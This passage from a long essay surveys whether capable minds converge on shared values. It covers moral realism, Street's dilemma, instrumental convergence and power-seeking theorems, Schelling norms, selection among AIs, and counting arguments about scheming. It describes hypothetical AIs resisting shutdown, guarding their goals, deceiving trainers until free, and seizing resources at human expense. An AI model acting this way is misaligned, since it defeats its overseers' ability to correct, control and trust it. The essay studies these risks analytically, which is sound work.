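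The comparison with mathematics is a fair answer to Mackie's worry that knowing moral facts would take a special sense, since mathematicians seem to manage without one. But mathematicians can check their work in ways that moral philosophers can't. A false assumption may lead to a contradiction, and a wrong calculation may make a rocket miss the Moon. Someone who believed that only red-haired people matter could apply this rule forever without running into a contradiction or a practical failure of that kind.

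The history of geometry also gives realists a reason to worry. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other assumptions. In the nineteenth century they found that they could deny it and get a different geometry that was just as consistent. Physicists can measure which geometry fits the space we live in. If ethics is like geometry but has nothing to measure, brilliant minds might agree about what follows from each moral system and still disagree about which one to live by.

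### When a mind's picture of the world changes

The writer William Gillis makes an argument that doesn't require moral truths. His *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* is about what happens when a mind's picture of the world changes so much that its goals no longer fit it. For example, a missionary who wants to save souls may stop believing in souls and then have to work out what she wants instead, if anything.

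Gillis thinks humans get through such crises because we don't have one fixed goal. Our priorities shift slightly between making coffee in the morning and walking home at night. We also imagine how other people see things and pick up some of their outlook. When a discovery upsets our beliefs, some of these perspectives hold up better than others, and we end up with a mixture. If there is no other way to survive such a crisis, any mind capable of pioneering science must let its values drift. A machine that kept paperclips as its goal then couldn't make the discoveries that would make it dangerous, and a machine that did make them might stop wanting paperclips.

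But many discoveries don't change our goals. A child who learns that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen still wants a drink, and a machine that learned quantum mechanics could still count paperclips. Goals are much harder to keep when they turn out to be about something that doesn't exist, such as souls. One of Gillis's examples of pioneering science was solving protein folding. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, and its objective stayed the same. This shows that a system can make some major scientific advances without changing its aims, but AlphaFold is a narrow program, so it doesn't refute a claim about minds that try to understand the whole world.

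Minds whose values drift also won't necessarily end up with the same values. Gillis suggests that many minds might come to value keeping as many options open as possible, but admits that a paperclip maximiser might instead drift to some weirder goal and then consume the universe. The argument gives us much less reason to expect capable minds to agree than to expect them to change.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

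Even if an AI discovers that killing people is wrong, it might not care. Philosophers call a person who knows what is right but doesn't care an amoralist. A professor of ethics, for instance, might write excellent papers on promising and give her students wise advice, yet break her own promises whenever she can get away with it. Psychopaths may be real-life amoralists.

Strict internalists deny that anyone can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. Dung argues that this shouldn't reassure us. Internalists usually accept that people like the professor can exist, but say she doesn't really mean it when she calls something wrong. They could say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Understood this way, internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't rule out such a machine.

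A realist might reply that real moral understanding tends to develop along with other kinds of understanding. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters morally may be closely linked to learning to notice what matters in general, and he cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, engineers might not be able to remove an AI's moral abilities without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

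Dung answers that moral ability is different from moral motivation. An AI could be better than any human at working out what it ought to do, yet have no desire to do it. Railton's evidence also comes from humans, whose abilities and motives develop together, which may not be true of machines. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which intelligence might make an AI kinder: kindness might be useful to it, it might have a lasting kindly disposition, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They found each insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately brought it about.

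Even if moral beliefs do motivate action, Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people might avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests. Many of us already avoid hearing how much we ought to give to charity. A paperclip maximiser might refuse to study ethics for the same reason it would refuse a pill that would make it benevolent.

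### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Most people think they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and that they should repay favours. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection explains this, much as it explains our fear of injury. She admits that the details are speculative and that culture and reasoning also shape what we value, but she thinks selection shaped the basic feelings we reason from. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill other men's children, and the mothers wouldn't hold it against them. If we had evolved more like ants, we might think our own survival mattered only when it helped the colony.

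Realists then have to say how natural selection is related to the moral truth, and Street thinks that both possible answers are bad.

If natural selection shaped our moral judgements without any relation to moral truth, trusting them is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Street argues that careful thinking won't help if natural selection has distorted most of our moral judgements, because we can only test them against one another.

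Street thinks biology can explain our moral beliefs more simply than by supposing that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Animals that felt they should return favours did well because they returned them, and this would have worked whether or not the feeling was correct. Similarly, a Venus flytrap benefits from closing on insects without recognising any truth about what it ought to do.

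Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it. On this view, that dependence explains why our values match the truth.

One of several realist replies comes from Skarsaune (2011), whose *Darwin and moral realism* considers two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, many of our judgements are true, because selection made us both enjoy things like food and company and think them worth having, even though it didn't favour these judgements for being true. If pleasure isn't usually good and pain isn't usually bad, we were badly wrong about morality anyway, and learning about evolution adds no new problem.

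*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of notes from a Harvard seminar, describes another common reply, that Street's argument proves too much. If the argument shows that our reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it should show the same about our reasons for belief. Whether fossils are a reason to believe in dinosaurs would then depend on our attitudes, and few people can accept that. This gives us reason to suspect that Street's argument is wrong, without identifying the flaw.

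### What the dilemma implies for other minds

Skarsaune's reply might work for aliens, if selection made them enjoy what they think is good. It is less likely to work for AI, which may not enjoy anything.

Street's argument can also be adapted to AI. Developers can reward a model for moral answers that people approve of, but they can't check whether those answers match an independent moral truth. A model would therefore learn the truth only by luck or because human judgements were already close to it. If an AI trained on human writing agrees with us about morality, that is little evidence that we are both right, because it learned its views from us. It would be much stronger evidence if intelligent ants on another planet had concluded independently that strangers matter.

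*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explores what arguments like Street's could mean for AI. If moral facts depend on attitudes, as Street thinks, different courses of evolution could lead to different moral facts. Intelligent lions might then reason flawlessly and reach a morality that suited lions, and more intelligence wouldn't bring them closer to ours.

Such arguments might also change an AI's values. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to accept that our favouritism towards our own species comes from tribal instincts and isn't justified. The AI might apply the same reasoning too widely and stop thinking that friends and family matter. It might also come to doubt its own values because humans helped to choose them, and humans are imperfectly rational products of natural selection. People sometimes doubt a religion that their parents pressed on them in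 a similar way. An AI that reasoned more about its values could therefore become less like us.

These arguments may not threaten all human values equally, though. Dale and Saad mention Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not concern for everyone's good. Caring about strangers doesn't obviously help anyone leave more descendants, so perhaps we discovered by reasoning that their lives matter as much as our own.

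This is probably the best argument that reason could lead other minds to impartial concern. But a value can be neither an adaptation nor a discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness spread so widely because of accidents in how our brains and cultures developed. If they are right, we can explain impartial concern without supposing that anyone discovered a moral truth.

### One end point, several or none

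There are positions between the view that all minds reach the same values and the view that minds can keep any values at all. Häggström describes a way to think about these positions, which he credits to Armstrong. As a mind revises its goals, it follows a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, such paths can end almost anywhere. If reason leads every capable mind to the moral truth and makes it act accordingly, they all end in the same place. The paths might also never settle down, or end in one of a few places.

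On this last possibility, minds that started with roughly human concerns might end up with the same values, while minds that started with very different concerns ended up elsewhere. Rain on a mountain range is a little like this, since drops that fall far apart on the same side of a ridge may reach the same sea, while drops that fall close together on opposite sides may not. Developers wouldn't then have to give an AI exactly the right goals, but they would have to give it starting goals that lead to the right values. Häggström notes that there might be several end points even if every mind followed the true morality, because that morality might sometimes allow more than one choice.

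We have little evidence about how many end points moral reflection has. People already agree about a lot, but Forethought gives reasons not to treat this as strong evidence that their values will converge. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. We also haven't done much moral reflection yet. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who decided that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to fill the universe with.

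A mind's goals might also change for reasons unrelated to morality. Bostrom points out that an agent might discard part of its goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth.

Human experience fits neither extreme well. People change their values when they think about them, but philosophers still disagree after centuries of moral philosophy. Humans may not be clever enough to reach agreement, or may not have thought about these questions for long enough.

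### Whether the values would be ours

Even if every capable mind did end up with the same values, we might not like them. Forethought argues that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. Future people would then be more likely to agree about what is right, but less likely to want to do it. If morality instead depends on what each person wants, people would find it easier to want what is right but would have little reason to agree about it.

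Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible, and every superintelligent machine will discover this and act on it. Such a machine would try to turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would kill us and reuse our matter. Dung says if our extinction were morally good, we probably shouldn't resist it.

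Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leave a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. But people could arrange this only if they could choose the machine's values, because a machine that always did what was morally best would convert our galaxy too.

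## The view that common pressures give all agents common aims

Sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals, but they have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water. Minds that face the same pressures might also become alike, without any of them discovering a moral truth. Every mind, evolved or engineered, has limited time, energy and knowledge, and most have to deal with other agents.

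On a modest version of this view, almost any agent will try to survive and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. On a bolder version, competing and cooperating with others also changes what agents want for its own sake.

### Why aliens might think like us

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we could converse with intelligent aliens if they were willing to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours.

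Minsky thought aliens would solve problems with the same methods we use, partly because all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations of them, too many for any creature to learn what each one means. Minds cope by dividing the scene into objects, such as a tree and a wolf, and learning about those. They also need goals, to decide how to spend their time, and ways to break hard problems into easier ones. Minsky saw no easy alternatives to these methods.

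Minsky's other reason was that simple searches keep turning up the same ideas. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, which are minimal computer programs. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, over and over. Minsky saw this as a primitive form of counting, and concluded that any mind that tries simple ideas first will discover arithmetic. It also won't find a slightly different arithmetic. If you leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, so you have only renamed the numbers.

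Minsky called his own arguments very weak. He discussed only arithmetic in detail, and suspected that the same was true of objects, causes and goals. He also thought the arguments might apply only to minds at an early stage, when they are still concerned with survival and with controlling their surroundings. The arguments are mostly about ideas rather than values, and creatures that share arithmetic could still value different things. On his list of what problem-solvers need, the item closest to a value is enough self-awareness to look after their own welfare.

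### From any goal to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) tried to derive something closer to values from having a goal alone. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, keep their goals from being changed, avoid being harmed, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

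A later piece, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play if it is broken, so it has a reason to armour itself, keep copies of its data in several places and watch for people who might deceive it. It also has a reason to stop anyone from making it want to play checkers too, because it would then spend less time on chess.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) describes audience members standing up, red in the face, to shout objections to this argument. One was that it applies only to evolved systems. But the chess robot's reasoning doesn't depend on having evolved. Animals fear fire because of natural selection, whereas the robot would flee because it had worked out that it couldn't play chess if it melted.

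Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents will pursue some of the same instrumental goals because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He thought "drive" was a misleading word for them, since most people have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody feels a drive to do it. He discussed five such goals, and gave exceptions:

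- **Staying in existence.** An agent that is still around next year can keep working towards its goal. But software that can copy itself may not care what happens to any one copy.
- **Keeping its final goals.** An agent will do more for its present goals if it still has them later. But if others can inspect its goals, it might change them to win their trust.
- **Becoming more intelligent and better informed.** This leads to better decisions, but it has costs. A young sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.
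- **Improving its technology.** Better tools produce more from the same materials, though developing them may cost more than they are worth to the agent.
- **Acquiring resources.** Matter and energy are useful for almost anything, given good enough technology. But an agent that arrives late may find that powerful rivals already hold them.

An agent with a modest goal could still use resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would never stop if using the resources had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

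### How often it pays to keep options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of this argument mathematically. In a small example of their result, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, which the agent can never leave. The right door leads to three rooms, and the agent can pick any one to stay in for good. Each of the four rooms holds a different reward, assigned at random.

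There are 24 ways to arrange the rewards. The largest is in the left-hand room in 6 of them and behind the right-hand door in the other 18, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up should go right in three cases out of four. If the left-hand room represents being switched off, most arrangements give the agent a reason to avoid it.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the possible states of the world. If the final states one action can lead to include a copy of the set another can lead to, plus some extra ones worth having, more shuffles favour the first action than the second. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive,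 even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as, roughly, how well an agent could do on average across many different goals. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one room gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two rooms gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4.

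The theorem covers agents that always choose optimally in a world with a finite number of states. The result about final states also assumes that the agent cares about its long-run average reward, so it doesn't mind what happens on the way. No real AI meets these conditions, although Turner tries to extend the theory to learned behaviour in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The theorem also predicts where agents tend to end up rather than how they get there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

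### Whether AI goals are random

The three-in-four result depends on the rewards being placed at random. If developers put the largest reward in the left-hand room nine times out of ten, the agent should go left nine times out of ten, however many rooms lie to the right. Turner and colleagues count every arrangement of rewards equally, but acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to choose good rewards. They add that designers may still find it hard to choose rewards that don't encourage an AI to seek power in harmful ways.

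In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks how a rational agent would tend to act if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open. But these tendencies can conflict. Power allows more choices later, so more plans begin by gaining it, which makes it likelier that one of those plans is best. Those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow says he has no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision. He thinks we need to assume something more definite about what an AI wants to predict that it will seek power in a dangerous way.

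In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. He considers an agent whose goals come from any distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules none out. He measures its power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries always let the agent make its favourite outcome a bit likelier, whatever that outcome is, the agent is practically certain to choose that option. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives could do nothing and leave things much as they would have been without it.

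But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then having more options may not matter. In an example from Tarsney, three lotteries each have a 1/6 chance of outcome C and differ only in their chances of A and B. The first option is a fixed lottery with a 1/2 chance of A and 1/3 of B. The second option lets the agent choose between a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and 1/2 of B and one with a 1/6 chance of A and 2/3 of B. The second option offers more choice, but every agent that prefers A to B will take the first, and every agent that prefers B to A will take the second. If the agent's goals are random, it is equally likely to take either option.

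Tarsney concludes that the idea that agents seek power by default is partly true but may not help us predict much. It should be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. His argument doesn't remove the main difficulty Gallow raises, because it describes what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals, whereas we know something about how developers choose and train AI systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow's view and adds that some arguments also need assumptions about how the systems are built. Those assumptions may not have to be very strong. An AI with a ten-year project has some reason to prevent people from switching it off in the second year, unless it expects someone else to finish the work.

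Other critics question particular steps. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent needn't be irrational if it gives up a goal, because once the goal has gone, the agent isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. That may be right about rationality, but an agent that plans ahead would resist the change while it still has the old goal, because it can foresee the result. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to promote a goal, and that two existing accounts don't support dangerous convergence.

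Heylighen objects that these scenarios usually imagine an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents have no single measure of success. A creature with many concerns is less likely to behave in extreme ways, because it will often stop one pursuit to attend to another. But having many concerns doesn't remove the pressure to gather resources. Squirrels store nuts and people save for retirement without having one overriding goal.

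### Shared means and opposed ends

If instrumental convergence is broadly right, many artificial minds will act as though they had some of our basic drives. They will avoid damage and secure a supply of energy, and may make copies of themselves, but they will do these things as means to other goals. A brewery and a hospital both need clean water, but they don't have a common purpose, and if they share a well that starts to run dry, their common need can bring them into conflict.

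Instrumental goals can also make agents behave well. An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive and keep its promises to them. Bostrom warns against relying on this. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate with people for years, then destroy them as soon as it expected to get more digits by doing so.

His exception about winning trust suggests how a means could become an end. If partners can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with one that will keep its word only while doing so benefits it. The agent might then make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had. It would now value something like loyalty for its own sake, though it adopted that goal for selfish reasons. This requires agents that can both alter their own goals and prove what those goals are, since an agent that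 couldn't alter its goals would have a strong incentive to pretend it had.

### Norms that strangers would expect of one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and one of Turner's co-authors, proposed in 2026 that very different civilisations could agree on some norms without meeting. His idea builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can coordinate without communicating if one option stands out. Two friends who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it.

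Critch imagines members of all kinds of successful civilisations answering a moral question, such as whether stealing is good or bad. Each tries to give the answer that most of the others will give, and knows that the others are doing the same. If most would say "good", the act is "Schelling-good".

He argues that they would call stealing bad. Any complicated system, whether a cell or a society, depends on its parts not constantly stealing from one another, and a civilisation that praised theft would waste a lot of effort guarding things. Almost anyone could find this argument because it is short, while arguments that stealing is good need contrived circumstances. Everyone can see this and expect others to see it too, so "bad" is the obvious answer to settle on. The claim is only that stealing counts against an action, so it allows for exceptions such as taking a boat to save someone from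 drowning.

This agreement would be impressive, but Critch is careful not to overstate it. A civilisation could recognise the expected answer and still steal, just as someone who never tips can tell a visitor that waiters expect tips. So even if Critch is right, the civilisations share an understanding of a norm, which needn't be a value that guides their choices. They might have an instrumental reason to follow it, since a reputation for theft would put off potential partners.

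Another objection is that other civilisations might divide up the question differently. Raiders might think it obvious that robbing their own people is bad but robbing foreigners is good. Critch replies that the argument against theft also applies between groups, because groups can form larger systems that benefit from trade. This is convincing when the groups need each other, but less so when one could take everything the other has and never meet anyone who minded. A civilisation made up of countless programs serving one central mind might not think about stealing at all, since everything would already belong to that mind.

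### Respecting values without sharing them

Two groups can live together peacefully without wanting the same things. In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a sect of people whose main ambition is to make paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they stack boxes of paperclips in their own backyards. Most of us don't share their enthusiasm, but we wouldn't normally see it as a problem.

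A mind can also share a human value without respecting anyone. The machine that would turn us into hedonium values pleasure, as most humans do. People who ask whether AI will have human values often mean both whether it will like what we like and whether it will leave us alone. Carlsmith thinks the difference between these questions is important. If the paperclip sect fairly acquired most of the galaxies and left everyone else safe with plenty of room, he would consider it a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of disaster from a massacre.

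Niceness, as Carlsmith uses the word, involves giving some weight to what others want because they want it. An AI that did this would have at least part of what we value in each other, even if its other interests were strange to us. An AI that respected our property only because it feared punishment would not, though we might be unable to tell the difference until it no longer feared punishment.

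Carlsmith suspects that humans came to value niceness for its own sake partly because it was useful. Tolerance and secure boundaries let people with different aims avoid damaging fights and gain from working together. But these benefits are clearest among parties of roughly equal power. Carlsmith thinks there may be important periods when humans and AI systems are close enough in power for these benefits to matter, though he doesn't claim that most agents would end up with our ethics. If niceness arose in humans partly because it was useful, we can ask whether competition among AIs would produce it too.

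### What selection among AIs would favour

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to make AIs worse. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection can act on anything, living or not, that varies, passes on its traits, and has some variants that spread better than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions, because developers build many versions, base new ones on those that do well, and abandon the rest. He expects companies and armies under pressure from rivals to tend to adopt AIs that need less supervision and gain more influence, even if those AIs sometimes deceive people. Hendrycks also doubts that the pressures that made humans cooperative would make AIs kind to us, since AIs might gain more by cooperating with one another than with slower and less capable humans.

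Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, also assumes that selection can act on AIs as it does on organisms, but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. He imagines two pairs of foragers, each with one who finds plenty of food and one who finds none. In the first pair, the lucky forager shares and both survive, while in the second, the lucky one keeps everything and the other starves. When the luck later changes, the generous forager gets help from the partner she saved, but the selfish one has nobody to ask and dies.

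In this story, a forager who already has plenty of food loses little by sharing, because more food would bring little benefit. Vallstrom thinks such diminishing returns are common. People's satisfaction with their lives, for instance, rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 adds about as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. He predicts that old civilisations and advanced AIs will be cooperative and have little reason to colonise whole galaxies. This might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if they could have arisen in many places.

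Vallstrom's experimental evidence is mixed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People reject unfair offers less often when the sum is larger, which Vallstrom counts as evidence that wealth makes people more cooperative. But they may just be unwilling to give up a lot of money. Some of the same studies also found that proposers offered a smaller share when there was more to divide.

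A bigger problem is that diminishing returns depend on what an agent wants. A tenth house does little for a person who already has nine, but a paperclip maximiser would value its billionth ton of steel as much as its first. Bostrom adds that even an agent that gained little from extra resources might expand across space, because one successful self-copying probe might be enough to start the expansion. Vallstrom's argument therefore works only if selection produces AIs whose wants are easily satisfied. The foragers' story also depends on the chance that each will need the other later, which gives a powerful AI little reason to help people who have nothing it will ever need.

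Selection of this kind wouldn't by itself make AIs evolved minds, because engineers and gradient descent still produce the basic designs, while developers and customers only choose among the results. Farmers chose among dogs in a similar way, but they began with an animal in which natural selection had already produced hunger, fear and attachment to its pack. If AIs designed and copied their own successors for many generations, and nobody controlled which ones spread, natural selection might come to account for their basic design, which would make them evolved minds even though they had no biological ancestors.

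AIs shaped by selection might still lack motives that are common in animals. An animal has only one body, but a program with a thousand copies loses little when someone deletes one, so selection might not favour a fear of deletion in each copy. A new copy works immediately, so there is little need for anything like parental love. Biologists use Hamilton's rule to predict when animals will help their relatives. Applied to identical copies, which share all their parameters, the rule suggests that they might make sacrifices for one another more readily than brothers do. Such AIs could be extremely loyal to their own copies and indifferent to everyone else.

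As long as people decide which AIs to keep, selection will favour those that please people. This could favour honesty and real helpfulness where people can check the results, but it could equally favour flattery where they can't. A patient who can't tell a correct diagnosis from a merely confident one may be just as happy to pay for either.

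## The view that training, not the size of the space, decides what an AI values

Customers and competitors can choose only among AIs that developers have already trained. The last of the six views holds that this training decides what an AI values. If so, we should study the training, and we can learn little from the number of other minds that could exist. Many people who fear AI instead begin with how few possible goals are compatible with human values and conclude that an AI is unlikely to end up with one.

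### The argument from counting goals

An AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a few of them are compatible with what people care about. So unless its training strongly favours those few, an AI will probably end up with a goal that isn't. People call this a counting argument. It is bolder than Yudkowsky's argument about minds of a trillion bits because it is meant to show what will probably happen, while Yudkowsky was only warning against claims about all minds.

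Its defenders think that good behaviour in training reveals very little about the goal behind it, not that developers pick goals at random. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might do this because it likes bright colours, moving its arm in smooth patterns, or your approving looks. You would get a red barn in each case, and you would find out which it liked only when the AI had other ways to get it.

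Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined a version of the argument about scheming, his term for when an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would have a reason to please its trainers until it was free to pursue that goal, and so would an AI that wanted to count sand. An AI that earns high marks without scheming has to want something close to what its trainers reward, so far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train AIs that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. He preferred a "hazy" form of the argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously, and he admitted that it was "not especially principled".

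### What the argument predicts about arithmetic

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will fail whenever they meet new data. One of their examples is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers to the 992 worked sums shortens that number by only about 4,000 digits. Almost all the remaining ways give wrong answers to nearly all the other sums. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly fail at new sums, but it learned to do them.

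Counting also predicts that bigger networks will do worse, because they can represent more kinds of nonsense. They usually do better.

Real networks can represent bad solutions as well as good ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced bad ones by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many were also close to a good network, so that fairly small changes to their internal numbers would turn one into the other. Ordinary training avoided all these bad solutions and found a network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

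A training method tends to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, which researchers call an inductive bias. Gradient descent is biased towards patterns that carry over to new cases, so one can't predict what it will find by counting the possible solutions.

That is a decisive objection to treating training as a lottery, but it shows less about which goals an AI learns. The ordinary rule for addition is far simpler than any rule that matches it on 992 sums and then gives wildly wrong answers on others. But when an AI has learned to treat people well, several fairly simple goals could explain its behaviour, such as caring about people or caring about approval, and it isn't obvious that the one we hope for is the simplest.

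### How to divide up the possibilities

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails if we apply it to every position in which the die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

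The principle also gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and you want the chance that the next cube's sides will be 1 centimetre or less. If every length is equally likely, the chance is 1/2. But you could equally well describe the same cubes by the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square centimetres. A cube with sides of 1 centimetre has a face of 1 square centimetre, so if every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If you describe them by volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, and every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8.

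The share of possible AI goals that are good for people also depends on how the goals are listed. Human happiness is one entry among millions on a list of things an AI might want to maximize, while helping people is one entry in three on a list of ways an AI might treat them (help, harm or ignore). Neither list contains any information about training.

Defenders of counting reply that the short list is rigged, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space on almost any description that doesn't have friendliness built in. A critic answered in 2026 that this is just a counting argument about counting arguments. The critic also pointed out that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce a blob of brain. Someone who knew only this would be very surprised to find that mice have legs. Legs are common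 because they help animals to survive, which we know from studying natural selection rather than from counting sequences. Training might favour kindness in a similar way, but we can't learn whether it does by measuring the space.

### What the count is still good for

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that people sometimes have to guess when they know very little. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, Chinese is a sensible guess. You then learn that he recently went golfing, even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. A guess based on counting venues would have been wrong about the golf, but that hardly shows that he had Mexican food on Saturday. Carlsmith thinks the success of neural networks on new data is similar, in that counting led to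 a wrong prediction there but we still have to make some guess about an AI's goals.

The restaurant example is more persuasive than it should be. A town has a thousand Chinese restaurants because many people there like Chinese food, so the number of restaurants is evidence about where Bob went. The number of possible goals doesn't reflect demand in this way, so it isn't the same kind of evidence about what an AI will value.

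Carlsmith's other, better reply is that anyone who thinks training disfavours schemers should name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Behaving the same way on new data as on old is not such a property, because a schemer wants the same thing all along and changes only its tactics.

Belrose and Pope suggest one such property. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. Deception also takes extra computation, since a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story. In a comment beneath the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that this extra computation is some evidence against scheming, but he suspects that it is very weak. His reason is that the argument is about powerful AIs,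 and any AI that powerful could manage a deception.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, proposes counting the possible settings of a network's internal numbers instead of the rules that those settings produce. A simple rule corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. Byrnes thinks that it still predicts strange goals, because helpfulness is only one of very many things a network could come to value, including aardvarks and abacuses. Another reader asked what the counting adds once we weight each possibility by its simplicity. Sceptics and defenders seem to agree that the answer now depends on how the possibilities are weighted, and nobody can yet measure what share of a large network's settings would make it care about people.

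### Working out the odds

Strong enough evidence can outweigh even a very low starting probability. The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by how strongly the evidence favours one side. Suppose the odds against an AI having human-like values start at 1,000,000 to 1, and its training gives evidence that favours such values by 10,000,000 to 1. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 91%.

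A small number of tests can provide evidence that strong. If a mind with human-like values always passes a yes-or-no test, and any other mind passes half the time by luck, each pass doubles the odds that the mind has human-like values. After 24 passes on independent tests like this, the evidence favours human-like values by more than 16 million to 1. Training involves far more than 24 examples, and it changes the networks that fail.

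But suppose the other mind also passes every test, because it has worked out what the examiners want. Each pass then multiplies the odds by one, so they are still 1,000,000 to 1 against after a billion passes. Only the prior and the inductive bias affect the odds. If gradient descent were a thousand times more likely to find human-like values than their share of the space suggests, the odds would improve to 1,000 to 1 against, and further passes would not change them. If it were ten million times more likely, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour, even without the tests.

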